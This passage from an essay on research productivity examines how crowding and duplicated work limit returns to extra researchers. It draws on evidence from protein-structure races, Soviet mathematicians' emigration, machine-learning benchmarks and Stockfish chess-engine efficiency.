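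AI may not have followed the pattern of other large fields. Park and colleagues cite several studies that found rising disruptiveness in young or fast-changing fields, including AI. New approaches may have opened up as fast as researchers arrived, and a new method can make a field's established papers irrelevant. The CD index may exaggerate the rise, though, because researchers who switch to a fashionable method stop citing the old one whether or not the new one is much better.

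AI tools could also add to the large number of papers in other sciences. *More papers, fewer breakthroughs*, an analysis of a large database of papers, finds that AI use has spread across almost every discipline while publication volume has risen sharply. It raises the concern that scientists will have less reason to attempt slow, risky projects when publishing is so easy. That is plausible, but these two trends don't by themselves show that AI has narrowed what scientists study.

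### Why citations can't give the effect of one more researcher

Chu and Evans's measures of concentration and turnover compare papers' citations with one another, so they may not show whether a whole field is advancing faster. If every researcher in a field became twice as inventive and the field advanced twice as fast, the top 1% of papers could still receive the same share of citations, and the ranking might be just as stable.

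Successful fields also attract people. Suppose a breakthrough opens up a new area and thousands of researchers move in to develop it. Most of the field's papers then cite the breakthrough, and the average paper becomes less disruptive. The breakthrough caused both the growth and the change in citations, but an economist who compared the field before and after might conclude that the newcomers had slowed it down.

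Even an accurate figure for the average paper wouldn't show how much an extra researcher adds. A newcomer might write two forgettable papers but free a colleague to finish an important one, or might write an important paper that a rival would have published a month later. To measure the newcomer's contribution, economists need to know what the field would have produced without them, which requires a change in the number of researchers that was unrelated to how promising the field was.

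## Races, duplicate discoveries and sudden changes in researcher numbers

The collapse of the Soviet Union brought a sudden inflow of researchers into American mathematics, which economists have used to measure how newcomers affect a field. Priority races, in which several teams try to publish the same discovery first, show duplicated work directly. But most studies of inflows or races measure how much competition harms individual researchers, and the harm to the field can be much smaller.

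### How often teams make the same discovery

In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton collected 264 cases in which people had made the same discovery independently. A review on the legal site Jotwell notes that inventors have also often come up with significant new technologies at nearly the same time. These examples show that duplication happens, but not how common it is, because nobody has a matching list of the discoveries that only one person made.

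Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, counted both in structural biology, where teams work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require a team to upload its structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive hides the structure until the paper comes out, usually two to six months later. If another team uploads the same structure during those months, each team must have finished its work without seeing the other's result.

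Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of the field's 67,297 projects. About 5% of projects were therefore in a late race, but only about 2.5% were redundant, since each race had a winner.

In the protein data, a rival scoops about 3% of projects between submission and publication. In an older survey, cited by Hill and Stein (2025) in *Race to the Bottom*, nearly two-thirds of scientists said a rival had beaten them to a discovery at least once. Both figures can be right because scientists take this risk many times over a long career. A scientist who takes a 3% risk 35 times has a 66% chance of losing at least once. Most scientists can therefore have been scooped even if very little of the field's work is redundant.

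The true amount of duplication is higher than 2.5%, because this method misses teams that gave up before uploading anything.

### The loser's loss and society's loss

Losing a race hurts, though less than scientists fear. Hill and Stein compared the losing papers with the winning ones:

| Outcome for the losing team | Effect of being scooped |
|---|---|
| Chance of publishing the paper | 2.6% lower |
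| Chance of publishing in a top-ten journal | nearly 20% lower |
| Citations to the paper | 21% fewer |
| Chance of still uploading proteins five years later | about 6% lower |
| Citations to the scientists' later work | 20% fewer |

The losing paper still receives 44% of the pair's citations. Most of the gap comes from the journals the papers appear in, and it shrinks to 4% after adjusting for that. The 822 structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed expected a 59% citation penalty and a 27% chance of being scooped between submission and publication.

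These estimates would be too large if better teams tended to win, but the order of finish was hard to predict from the teams' reputations and experience. Structural biology is also unusual because each protein has one right answer. Two economists working on the same question will usually write less similar papers.

Society bears very little of the loser's loss. If readers cite the winner instead of the loser, credit moves from one team to another, but the protein's structure is known either way. Society loses the work spent finding the structure a second time. Hill and Stein's companion paper uses an estimate of $120,000 per structure, which puts the cost of the 1,668 redundant projects at about $200 million over 19 years. That work isn't a total waste, because the second paper mostly serves to confirm the first, and a field that never repeated its experiments would make more mistakes.

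The waste can be smaller still when a team learns early that it has been scooped. Teams that were scooped after their first experiments but before uploading took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams scooped later. They used the time to add more structures and study what the protein does, often building on the winner's result, so some of the work that began as duplication produced something new.

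### Rushing, and doing the work again

Racing also affects how well scientists do the work. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein used facts available before anyone started on a protein, such as its type and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how many citations it would attract. Proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 60% more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th. Teams also finished work on them more than two months sooner, and the resulting structures scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on objective measures of quality.

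Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain why work on promising proteins is of lower quality. Hill and Stein tested this by looking at publicly funded groups whose mission was to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups cared less about publishing first, and only about 20% of their structures ever appeared in a journal, against more than 80% for everyone else. If difficulty were the explanation, the quality of their work on promising proteins should have dropped just as much, but it dropped less.

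In an experiment, they also asked 309 structural biologists how they would finish an imaginary project. Respondents who were told that a rival was probably working on the same thing planned to take 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that nobody else was working on it. The group told about a rival also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower on an index of care. Researchers in other sciences gave broadly similar answers, but only about 8% of those contacted for that wider survey completed it. What people say about an imaginary project also may not match what they do.

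Rushing does harm in structural biology mainly because later teams usually can't start from where the first one stopped. Hill and Stein give the example of a scientist who could spend a year on a good structure but rushes out a poor one in six months. Anyone who wants the good version has to grow new crystals and spend the full year, so the field puts eighteen months of work into a structure that could have taken twelve.

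Later teams recover about 75% of the quality lost to racing. On average, the first improved version appears after 3.1 years. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971, and suggest that racing may account for 13% to 40% of spending in the field. The upper end is hard to believe because it counts every repeated structure as a consequence of racing, including those no better than the original. Scientists would surely have redone some structures anyway as their equipment improved.

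### From duplicated work to λ

None of this gives λ directly, because λ depends on how duplication changes when the field grows. If 20% of all work were redundant whatever the number of researchers, doubling the researchers would still double the useful work, and λ would be 1. Suppose instead that the redundant share, w, rises in proportion to the number of researchers. Useful work is then S × (1 − w), and the exponent on effort is

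λ = (1 − 2w) / (1 − w)

| Measure of redundant work in structural biology | w | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that lost a late race | 2.5% | 0.97 |
| Repeated structures, strictest count | 13% | 0.85 |
| Repeated structures, broadest count | 40% | 0.33 |

Only the broadest count brings λ anywhere near the average of 0.2 from patent regressions. Structural biology is competitive and secretive, and its problems are clearly defined and visible to everyone, so duplication should be worse there than in most fields. If λ is about 0.85 even in this field, duplicated discoveries alone are unlikely to explain an average of 0.2. The weak point in this argument is that no archive records the teams that abandon a project early, and they could add a lot to w.

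Counting structures would miss most of the damage, because each rushed structure and each later correction counts as a new result. A crowded field can therefore look as productive as an uncrowded one.

### When an extra team is useful

How wasteful an extra team is depends on the stage of the project. In Hill and Stein's model, luck matters only at the start. For a protein, the start is roughly the stage of getting it to form crystals, which may fail. Somebody is more likely to succeed if several teams try at once. Once one team has crystals, the rest of the work is fairly predictable, and a second team adds nothing.

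Structural biologists once had an informal rule. When a team announced that it had crystallised a protein, other teams usually left it alone to finish. The rule broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins were left. This breakdown is a form of crowding, because a few dozen laboratories can keep such a rule more easily than a few thousand.

Kevin Boudreau, Nicola Lacetera and Karim Lakhani (2011) found a similar benefit from extra attempts in software contests. More entrants lowered the average competitor's effort, but on uncertain problems they also raised the chance of an exceptional solution.

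Both effects can occur together because a sponsor needs only one excellent entry. Suppose ten people enter and each has a 2% chance of finding an exceptional solution. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 18%. If ten more people enter and everyone gets discouraged, so that each person's chance drops to 1.8%, the overall chance still rises to 30%. Doubling the number of entrants raises the chance of success by two-thirds, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.7.

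However, a contest is a narrow test because everyone works on the one problem the organiser chose, whereas researchers in a growing field can switch problems when theirs gets crowded.

### Soviet mathematicians in America

*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) studies a whole field that received a sudden inflow of people. For decades, Soviet mathematicians had little contact with the West. Soviet authorities opened their letters and required special permission to publish abroad, and Soviet and American mathematicians came to specialise in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics.

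After the Soviet Union collapsed, about 1,050 of its mathematicians emigrated, and 336 of them went to the United States, which had about 29,400 active mathematicians. The newcomers published an average of 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with 7 for the Americans. In the ten fields where Soviet mathematics had been relatively strongest, they soon wrote about 12% of the papers published in America.

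Few people expected the Soviet Union to fall, so American mathematicians hadn't chosen their subjects with this competition in mind. Borjas and Doran could therefore compare Americans whose earlier work overlapped with Soviet mathematics to those whose work didn't. After 1992, an American whose mix of fields matched the Soviet mix perfectly would publish 0.13 fewer papers a year than one whose mix was unrelated to it. Over 17 years, that is 2.2 papers, or about a third of the average American's output.

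That comparison is between two extremes. Among the ten most prolific Americans, the highest correlation with the Soviet mix was 0.63. Still, American mathematicians, especially young ones, became more likely to stop publishing if their interests overlapped with the Soviets', and many moved to less productive universities.

To see whether mathematics as a whole lost anything, Borjas and Doran compared what the Americans and the newcomers actually published with an estimate of what the Americans would have published without the Soviet influx. The last two rows below are calculated from their figures.

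| Per year | Papers, 1992–1999 | Papers, 1992–2008 | Citations, 1992–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected without the influx | 9,482 | 7,548 | 38,194 |
| Actual, Americans | 8,875 | 7,399 | 36,668 |
| Actual, newcomers | 371 | 432 | 2,945 |
| Change in the total | −236 | +284 | +1,418 |
| Change ÷ newcomers' output | −0.64 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Rough 95% range | −1.6 to 0.4 | −0.1 to 1.4 | −1.1 to 2.1 |

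The fifth row gives rough estimates of λ if we use the newcomers' own output to measure the research effort they added. A value of 1 would mean that the Americans lost nothing, and a value of 0 would mean that every Soviet paper displaced an American one. The estimates differ even in sign, and the two columns for 1992 to 2008 are compatible with anything from complete displacement to none.

Another problem is that the prediction for 1992 to 1999, which extends each mathematician's earlier career pattern, was far too low even for the Americans who had least to do with Soviet mathematics. They published 1,253 papers a year, compared with a predicted 901. Perhaps people and money moved into their fields to escape the competition, or something else changed in the 1990s and the estimated effect of the newcomers includes the effect of that change.

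### Why the total barely moved

Borjas and Doran attribute the flat total to universities creating few new jobs. Between 1990–91 and 1994–95, the number of full-time faculty with doctorates in PhD-granting mathematics departments rose only from 6,008 to 6,147. When a Soviet mathematician took a post, an American often ended up with a heavier teaching load elsewhere or a job on Wall Street.

This makes the study a much weaker test of λ than it first appears. If the newcomers mostly filled posts that Americans would otherwise have held, research effort hardly increased, and output should stay flat whatever λ is. Limited journal space could also have kept the number of published papers flat, even if mathematicians were proving more theorems. The study does clearly show that people can crowd one another out of jobs. A government that paid for new posts along with new researchers might get a very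 different result.

The newcomers also brought decades of unfamiliar mathematics. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, told the *New York Times* in 1990 that he had asked everyone in America who might help with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, and then found that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. The share of American citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled. In the Jones equation, the usable stock of ideas rose along with the number of people, so even a clear increase in total output wouldn't have isolated λ. Americans who wrote papers with a newcomer avoided the general fall in highly cited work, although they may have been stronger mathematicians to begin with.

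Wars can separate these two changes by cutting scientists off from foreign work while leaving them in their jobs. *Frontier knowledge and scientific production* examines one such case, the wartime collapse of international science. This kind of evidence is mainly about φ, because it shows how much researchers depend on other people's discoveries. Lower output after such a break is not evidence for or against crowding.

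### When colleagues leave

If crowding were the only way researchers affected one another, those who stayed in a field would become more productive when others left. With a λ of 0.5, losing 10% of a field's researchers would raise each remaining researcher's output by about 5%.

Borjas and Doran summarise several studies of such losses, none of which found this gain. Fabian Waldinger found that when star scientists left Germany in the Nazi era, their doctoral students suffered, but the colleagues they left behind did no worse than before. Pierre Azoulay and two others found that when a star scientist dies, the star's co-authors become much less productive.

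These results show that close collaborators and supervisors are hard to replace, so losing them can offset any benefit from less crowding. They don't show the effect on a whole field. After a star scientist dies, co-authors may publish less while outsiders take up the problems the star used to dominate, and a study that follows only the co-authors would miss the outsiders' work.

### Returns to extra research money

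Studies of research spending can count gains to outsiders, which studies of rivals leave out. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen (2013) separately estimated how much other firms gain by learning from a firm's research and how much they lose when it takes their business. They found that the gains outweigh the losses. Lost business, like lost citations, is largely a transfer between rivals, so this is good evidence that society gains more from research than the firms that pay for it do.

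Pierre Azoulay and co-authors traced private patents back to grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. This has the advantage of crediting a grant with patents by firms that received none of its money.

Studies like these show that extra research is worth having, but its return can be high even when λ is low. If the average grant leads to ten patents and an extra grant leads to three, λ is 0.3, and the extra grant may still be an excellent use of public money.

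The result also depends on who receives the money. In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) surveyed professors at about 150 US institutions and asked how much salary they would give up for more research funding or less administrative work. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for a dollar of funding. People who expect to do more with a resource should offer more for it, so Bertolotti and colleagues used the answers to estimate how productive each professor expects to be. Within a major field, a professor at the 90th percentile expects to produce about 52 times as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. Within narrower specialities, the ratio is about 29.

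They calculate that moving money and time to the right people could raise scientific output by about 160%. They reasonably describe such figures as plausible upper bounds. The figures rest on hypothetical choices, and a professor who overrates his own work will look productive. The model also treats each professor's output as independent of everyone else's, so it can't show whether ten highly productive people given more money would pursue the same discovery.

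Such a wide spread in productivity suggests that adding weaker researchers could make a headcount-based estimate of λ very low, even in an uncrowded field.

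## Estimates from machine-learning benchmarks

Machine-learning researchers report most results as scores on shared benchmarks, so anyone can look up the best score at a given date and roughly how many papers people were writing then. Besiroglu used such records in his 2020 thesis, *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?*, to estimate how progress responds to the number of researchers.

### Besiroglu's thesis

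He followed 93 benchmarks, mostly in computer vision and language processing, and inferred the amount of research from publications. He found that the marginal return to researchers fell steeply (the standing-on-toes effect) and that past progress helped later researchers (the standing-on-shoulders effect). The help from past progress did not make up for the crowding, so research productivity fell by 4% to 26%, depending on the subfield and the version of the model.

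These are presumably yearly rates, like those of Bloom and colleagues. After ten years, a researcher would produce about two-thirds as much if productivity fell 4% a year, and about a twentieth as much if it fell 26% a year. The 4% rate is slower than the decline Bloom and colleagues found for the whole US economy, and the 26% rate is more than twice as fast as any in their main results.

To see how the findings fit together, suppose research effort grows by 20% a year and the technology by 10%, with a λ of 0.2 and a φ of 0.5. Crowding lowers each researcher's output by about 16% a year and past progress raises it by 5%, so absolute output per researcher falls by about 11% a year. If we measure output by percentage growth instead, the fall is about 21%, because a 1% improvement requires a larger absolute gain as the technology advances.

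Most of the decline in this example would stop if the field stopped growing. If λ is 1, as Bloom and colleagues assume, the decline would continue even with a constant number of researchers. If Besiroglu is right about crowding, future progress in machine learning depends much more on how fast the field grows than Bloom and colleagues' assumption implies.

His design has a clear advantage over a study of a single economy because the 93 benchmarks became popular at different times. At similar scores, some have many researchers and others few, which is the kind of variation needed to tell λ from β. But machine learning grew quickly from a small base, and as in Kortum's model, annual data from a young field can appear to show a standing-on-toes effect even if there is none.

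### Scores that can't pass 100%

Accuracy has a ceiling, and the most popular benchmarks tend to be the ones on which researchers have made the most progress. An analyst could therefore attribute slower progress to crowding among researchers when the ceiling caused it.

Suppose the best model's accuracy on a benchmark rises from 80% to 90%, 95% and 97.5% in successive years, while the number of papers doubles each year. The yearly gain in percentage points halves each time the number of papers doubles, so an analyst using that measure would estimate λ at −1, meaning that researchers destroy one another's work. If the analyst used the error rate instead, the estimate would be 0, because errors halve every year regardless of the number of papers.

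Besiroglu ran a counterfactual that removed the difficulty of nearing a perfect score. Another remedy is a scale without a ceiling. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) defines the technology level A as the odds of a correct answer, which is accuracy divided by the error rate. A model that is right 90% of the time has an A of 9, and one that is right 95% of the time has an A of 19. The paper measures growth as the change in the natural logarithm of A.

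| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points gained | Growth of A (log change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 5 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 | 0.75 |
| 95% | 97.5% | 2.5 | 0.72 |
| 98% | 99% | 1 | 0.70 |

On this scale, an improvement from 98% to 99% counts for more than three times as much as one from 50% to 55%. Besiroglu and his co-authors chose the scale partly because it fits the known tendency of a model's error rate to fall as a power of the compute used to train it.

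The odds scale corrects too little if the true ceiling is below 100%. If 5% of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a perfect model would score 95%, and a model that improves from 90% to 92.5% has removed half of its avoidable errors. On the odds scale, this counts as growth of 0.32, whereas halving the errors on a benchmark with no wrong answers in its key would count as about 0.7.

Ceilings have become a bigger problem since 2020. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how models solve a benchmark's easy questions first, which leaves fewer questions that distinguish strong models from each other. It cites SuperGLUE, a set of language tests on which models overtook people within eighteen months of its release. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) compares 39 major models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, and finds that the best scores passed 90% at different times on different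 benchmarks. Anyone who wants a long series therefore has to join old benchmarks to new ones, and the result depends on how they do it. The 39-model comparison is provisional because it has scores for only 42% of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

Algorithmic efficiency has no such ceiling, and Epoch AI and others use it to estimate the returns to software research.

### What a count of papers measures

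Papers are an imperfect measure of research effort, and the errors don't all point the same way.

Papers have more authors than they used to, as Charlie Harrison's data in *Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find?* show, so the estimate of λ depends on whether effort is measured in papers or authorships. If the number of papers on a problem rises fourfold, the average team doubles in size and yearly progress rises by half, λ is 0.29 with papers and 0.19 with authorships, ignoring any change in the level of the technology. The authorship figure is better only if the longer author lists reflect more researchers, and worse if the same people are signing more papers.

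A related problem is that successful papers count as both effort and output. On a benchmark that attracts few papers, a typical year might bring one paper and no new record, and a good year three papers and a record. One of those three papers may have set the record, and its success may have prompted the others. Either way, additional papers will appear to produce more progress than they do, and the regression will understate crowding.

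Other errors lower the estimate of λ. Many papers report a score on a popular benchmark but are about something other than beating the record, such as making a model smaller. If such papers multiply as a benchmark gets famous, measured effort will rise much faster than the effort aimed at the record. Random errors in the count also lower the estimate, as they do in the patent regressions.

Ideas also move between benchmarks. Besiroglu and his co-authors note that designs developed for ImageNet, an image-labelling benchmark, later improved systems for language, audio and games. Suppose half of a benchmark's yearly gains come from its own researchers and half from techniques invented elsewhere. If the number of its own researchers doubles and they produce twice as much, the total gain rises by only 50%. An analyst who compared the total gain with the number of the benchmark's own researchers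 would estimate λ at 0.58, even though there is no crowding.

This problem became far worse soon after the thesis. In 2020, researchers still typically set records with models built for one task. Companies now train general-purpose language models and test each one on dozens of benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* finds that scores rise together on benchmarks that test quite different skills. When one model sets records in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, the number of papers about any one of those benchmarks is a poor measure of the effort behind its record. An update to the thesis would need to count effort by company or by model, so the original estimates for 2020 can't simply be extended to later years.

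Failed projects also rarely appear in papers. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that the number of people in machine learning has made its research inefficient, because people in the same subfield study the same problems and reach similar conclusions. Since few of them publish failures, others waste time and computing power on methods already tried. The paper argues this from experience and doesn't measure how often work is duplicated this way.

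The problems described in the two complaints affect λ differently. Suppose a problem has ten candidate methods, only one of which works, and teams try one method each until somebody finds it. This takes 5.5 attempts on average if every failure is public, and 10 if every failure is secret and teams choose at random. The average is still 10 whether the teams work in the same year or one after another, so secrecy about failures makes every researcher less productive in small and large fields alike, which isn't crowding in the strict sense. Publishing failures would help most when researchers have time to read about one attempt before starting the next.

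### Adding compute

The thesis leaves out compute, a serious omission. According to earlier work that Besiroglu and his co-authors cite, differences in compute explain 71% of the variation in performance on ImageNet, and the compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months since deep learning took off. Researchers also need compute for their experiments, and METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes this as a substantial share of the cost of frontier AI research.

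The study with Emery-Xu and Thompson fills this gap for two tasks in computer vision. One is labelling the images in ImageNet, and the other is finding objects in the photographs of a benchmark called MS COCO. The data cover about 150 models from papers published between 2012 and 2021. For each model, the study relates three quantities:

- **Improvement.** This is the growth of A, on the odds scale, over the models that other researchers were using as a point of comparison at the time.
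- **Compute.** The authors estimated the computation in the final training run from details in the paper.
- **Human capital.** They trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers to reduce facts about each team, such as its members' past publications and citations, to a single number that predicts how well the paper will do.

The last measure explained more than half of the variation in later citations and journal quality among papers the network had not seen, four to five times as much as the usual measures, such as past citations.

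The regression compares papers from the same year because their teams could build on the same published knowledge. The numbers in brackets are standard errors.

| Task | Models | Exponent on compute | Exponent on human capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling images | 96 | 0.11 (0.02) | 0.25 (0.09) |
| Finding objects | 40 | 0.25 (0.11) | 0.35 (0.17) |
| Both together | 136 | 0.15 (0.02) | 0.28 (0.09) |

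Across both tasks combined, a team with twice the human capital improves on its rivals' models by about 21% more than an otherwise similar team. Twice the compute adds about 11%, and doubling both adds 34%. Removing a few models at random barely changes the estimates, and neither does comparing papers within periods of 6 or 18 months instead of a year.

The exponent of 0.28 describes the effect of one team getting stronger. It is close to the estimates of λ from patents, but λ describes the effect of the whole field getting bigger. If the number of teams doubled in 2018 and they all made one another less productive, every 2018 paper in the data would be affected about equally, so comparing papers within the same year would remove the effect.

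Diminishing returns within a team can be a reason to have more teams. Suppose a laboratory splits a project between two teams, each with half the people and half the compute. By the pooled estimates, each team achieves about 75% of the original improvement. If the two improvements can be combined, the total is about 50% larger than without the split. If only one can be used, it is about 25% smaller. The regression can't show which case is more common.

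The exponent on human capital has another weakness, which the authors acknowledge. Their measure has no natural unit, so nobody knows whether a score of 20 means twice as much talent as a score of 10. The square of the score would have predicted citations in the same order, but the exponent would have been 0.14. The exponent on compute doesn't have this problem, though it may be too low, because the authors could count only the final training run, not the trial runs before it.

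Even so, the study shows roughly how leaving out compute affects an estimate of λ. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 20% a year and compute per project doubles every six months, or fourfold a year. If we ignore depletion, the pooled exponents imply that the extra researchers raise yearly progress by 5% and the extra compute raises it by 22%. An analyst who ignored compute would attribute both gains to the researchers and report a λ of about 1.4.

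Over time, leaving out compute probably makes crowding look milder than it is. Besiroglu found strong crowding anyway, so the omission weakens his conclusion less than it first seems to. This reasoning would not hold for a period when the number of researchers grew faster than compute, leaving each with fewer experiments to run. The growth of compute in the 2010s suggests that this was unusual, at least for the projects behind the leading models, though many academics had a different experience.

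The study provides less evidence about depletion, because the comparison within years also absorbs the effect of past progress. Its growth forecasts use an assumed value of 0.5 for φ. Some versions of the regression include a time trend, which has a positive coefficient. Taken at face value, this means that a team with the same staff and compute beat its rivals' models by a larger margin in later years. That would suggest better models were getting easier to find, but it could also mean that researchers were increasingly comparing their work with outdated models.

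### Shrinking records and a broader index

Two other studies use many more benchmarks than the thesis, but neither can detect crowding.

*Power Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Jaime Sevilla, treats benchmark records like records in speedrunning, the hobby of finishing video games as fast as possible. In both, improvements tend to get smaller as records accumulate, and the paper models this decline as a power law. The machine-learning data contain 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks up to November 2021, an average of fewer than four per benchmark, so the shape of the decline is much less certain than in speedrunning. The model still predicts future scores better than assuming no improvement.

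Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, a summary of the same work, concludes from the model that benchmarks were not yet close to saturation and that about one improvement in fifty should be more than ten times as large as other recent ones. Such jumps make short series unreliable, because an analyst with four improvements per benchmark will usually see no such jump, and any that does occur will dominate the estimate for its year.

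Improvements on a benchmark could get smaller for reasons other than crowding. In Kortum's model, records become rarer even when one person does all the searching. To detect crowding, Erdil and Sevilla would have had to compare how improvements shrank on benchmarks with many people working on them and on benchmarks with few, but their data contain no measure of effort.

Douglas and Verstyuk do have measures of effort. They built their index from 8,858 pairs of a task and a dataset, nearly a hundred times as many as in the thesis, and related it to compute and labour. But they assume that doubling compute and labour together doubles their combined contribution (constant returns), which rules out crowding. They also find that the state of the art has grown at a roughly constant exponential rate, which makes a drastic fall in progress itself unlikely. If research productivity fell, it was mainly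 because effort rose, as in most of the cases that Bloom and colleagues studied.

### Are the published gains real?

All these studies use published scores without checking them. Some researchers have rerun competing methods under the same conditions and often found smaller gains than those published.

An early example comes from metric learning, in which a model learns to place similar images close together. Papers in the late 2010s often claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of methods that were ten years old. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) compared old and new methods using the same neural network and the same amount of tuning, and found that the real improvement was marginal at best. The newer papers had often used a stronger network than the older ones but credited the whole gain to their new method. Some had also chosen their settings using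 scores on the test data.

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test on the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* compares many published changes to the design in a shared set-up. Most made no meaningful difference. The changes that did help were mostly either minor or developed in the same code the team used for its tests, which suggests that the reported benefits of the others depended on details of their original implementation.

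More recent checks of optimisers, the rules that adjust a model's numbers during training, have reached similar conclusions. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compares ten optimisers with AdamW, the standard choice. Inventors of new optimisers had claimed to make training 1.4 to 2 times as fast. When Wen and colleagues carefully tuned every optimiser, including AdamW, the best were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on a model with 100 million adjustable numbers, but only 1.1 times as fast on one with 1.2 billion. Most of the gain from a small experiment can therefore disappear at the scale where companies would use it.

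Luck causes much of the difficulty in measuring progress on reasoning methods. Researchers often test these methods on AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, so one extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points. If a model has a 40% chance of solving each problem, luck alone will typically move its score by about 9 points either way. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that scores also changed with the random seed, the wording of the prompt and the hardware. When these were held fixed, most methods based on reinforcement learning brought only modest gains, well below what their inventors had reported, while the gains from training on worked solutions held up better.

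Such results are unsurprising given researchers' incentives. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) argues that researchers who try to raise a single score usually change several things at once, so nobody can tell which change helped. It also says that reviewers tend to mistake complexity and scale for depth, which discourages the small, clean experiments that would separate the effects of these changes.

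Critics have long warned that researchers will overfit a benchmark by gradually fitting their models to the quirks of its test data. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, discusses both this criticism and why benchmarks have worked as well as they have. Probably the best evidence that progress on benchmarks isn't mostly an illusion comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), which tested existing models on new images collected by the original procedure. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points, but even after years of competition on the same test data, the models that had done better on the old images also did better on the new ones, by a slightly larger margin.

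These results are compatible. The networks of 2019 were much better at recognising images than those of 2012, even though many individual papers in between contributed nothing, or credited their own methods with gains that came from a stronger network or more compute.

### How false gains distort the estimates

Wrongly credited gains matter little in a study of the state of the art, because the best score still rose. They matter more in a study such as the one co-written by Emery-Xu and Thompson, which measures each paper's improvement over models that its rivals were using. If teams with more people and compute also spend more time tuning their own model than the ones they compare it with, part of the apparent return to people and compute comes from unfair comparisons.

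Lucky scores can also distort the state of the art. Suppose every team on a new benchmark has an equally good method, and luck shifts each team's score with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. The best published score will be above the true accuracy, and the gap will grow with the number of teams.

| Teams | Best score minus true accuracy | Apparent λ if the number of teams doubles |
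|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 points | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.93 points | 0.21 |
| 100 | 1.25 points | 0.13 |

Nobody in this example has discovered anything, but an analyst would find positive, steeply diminishing returns to researchers, which is close to the pattern in the thesis. Luck can't explain all of the thesis's result, because real gains on most benchmarks of the 2010s were far larger than half a point. But it could matter a good deal on mature benchmarks, where a new record might beat the old one by a few tenths of a point.

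A lucky record also hides later progress. If a model with a true accuracy of 90.0% scores 90.6%, a better one that scores 90.4% won't count as an improvement. The field will seem to have stalled until a model beats 90.6%, and this will look like depletion.

False gains bias the estimate of λ only if their share of measured progress changes with the size of the field. If half of measured progress were false every year, regardless of how many people were working, research productivity would be half as high as it seems, but λ would be unaffected. Suppose instead that research effort grows tenfold and the real share of measured progress falls from 80% to 40% because more teams are competing over smaller differences. A measured λ of 0.5 would then correspond to a true value of 0.2. If the field became more careful as it grew, for example because more people shared their code and checked one another's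 results, the measured λ would be too low, and some of the apparent crowding would be due to false gains disappearing.

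## Estimates from the efficiency of software

Algorithmic efficiency, unlike a benchmark score, has no ceiling at 100%. Gains in it are also measured as multiples, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between accuracy, errors and odds. Even a benchmark that every new model passes stays useful, because the compute needed to pass it can keep falling.

Some parts of a program have their own limits on how much they can improve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of code that runs at 50% efficiency, which can improve by a factor of two at most.

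Efficiency is also harder to observe than a score. Erdil and colleagues explain that an analyst can either choose a benchmark and a passing mark and track the resources needed to reach it, or fit a model to many systems and extract an average. Neither approach is fully satisfactory, because one improvement can save different amounts on different problems. Suppose an old method takes n² steps on a problem of size n, and a new one takes n × log₂(n). The new method is about 100 times as efficient when n is 1,000, and about 50,000 times when n is a million. Both figures are correct, but they would lead to different values of β and r.

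### A chess engine with daily records

The best software data come from Stockfish, the open-source chess program. Developers propose changes to its code, called patches, and a platform called Fishtest tries them out on many computers. Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests completed per day as research effort. For output they had 255 measurements of Stockfish's Elo rating, a scale of playing strength on which the gap between two players predicts how often each will win. They converted ratings into efficiency with the formula

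gain in efficiency = e^(gain in Elo ÷ 143)

so about 99 extra points count as much as doubling the computation. They then fitted the Jones equation with random shocks, as they had done for US productivity, but allowed for occasional large jumps like the one in 2020.

| | Best estimate | Standard error | Effect of a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 | Twice the tests: progress 31% faster at once |
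| β | 0.476 | 0.066 | Twice the efficiency: growth rate 28% lower |
| r | 0.825 | 0.15 | Twice the tests: efficiency 77% higher in the long run |

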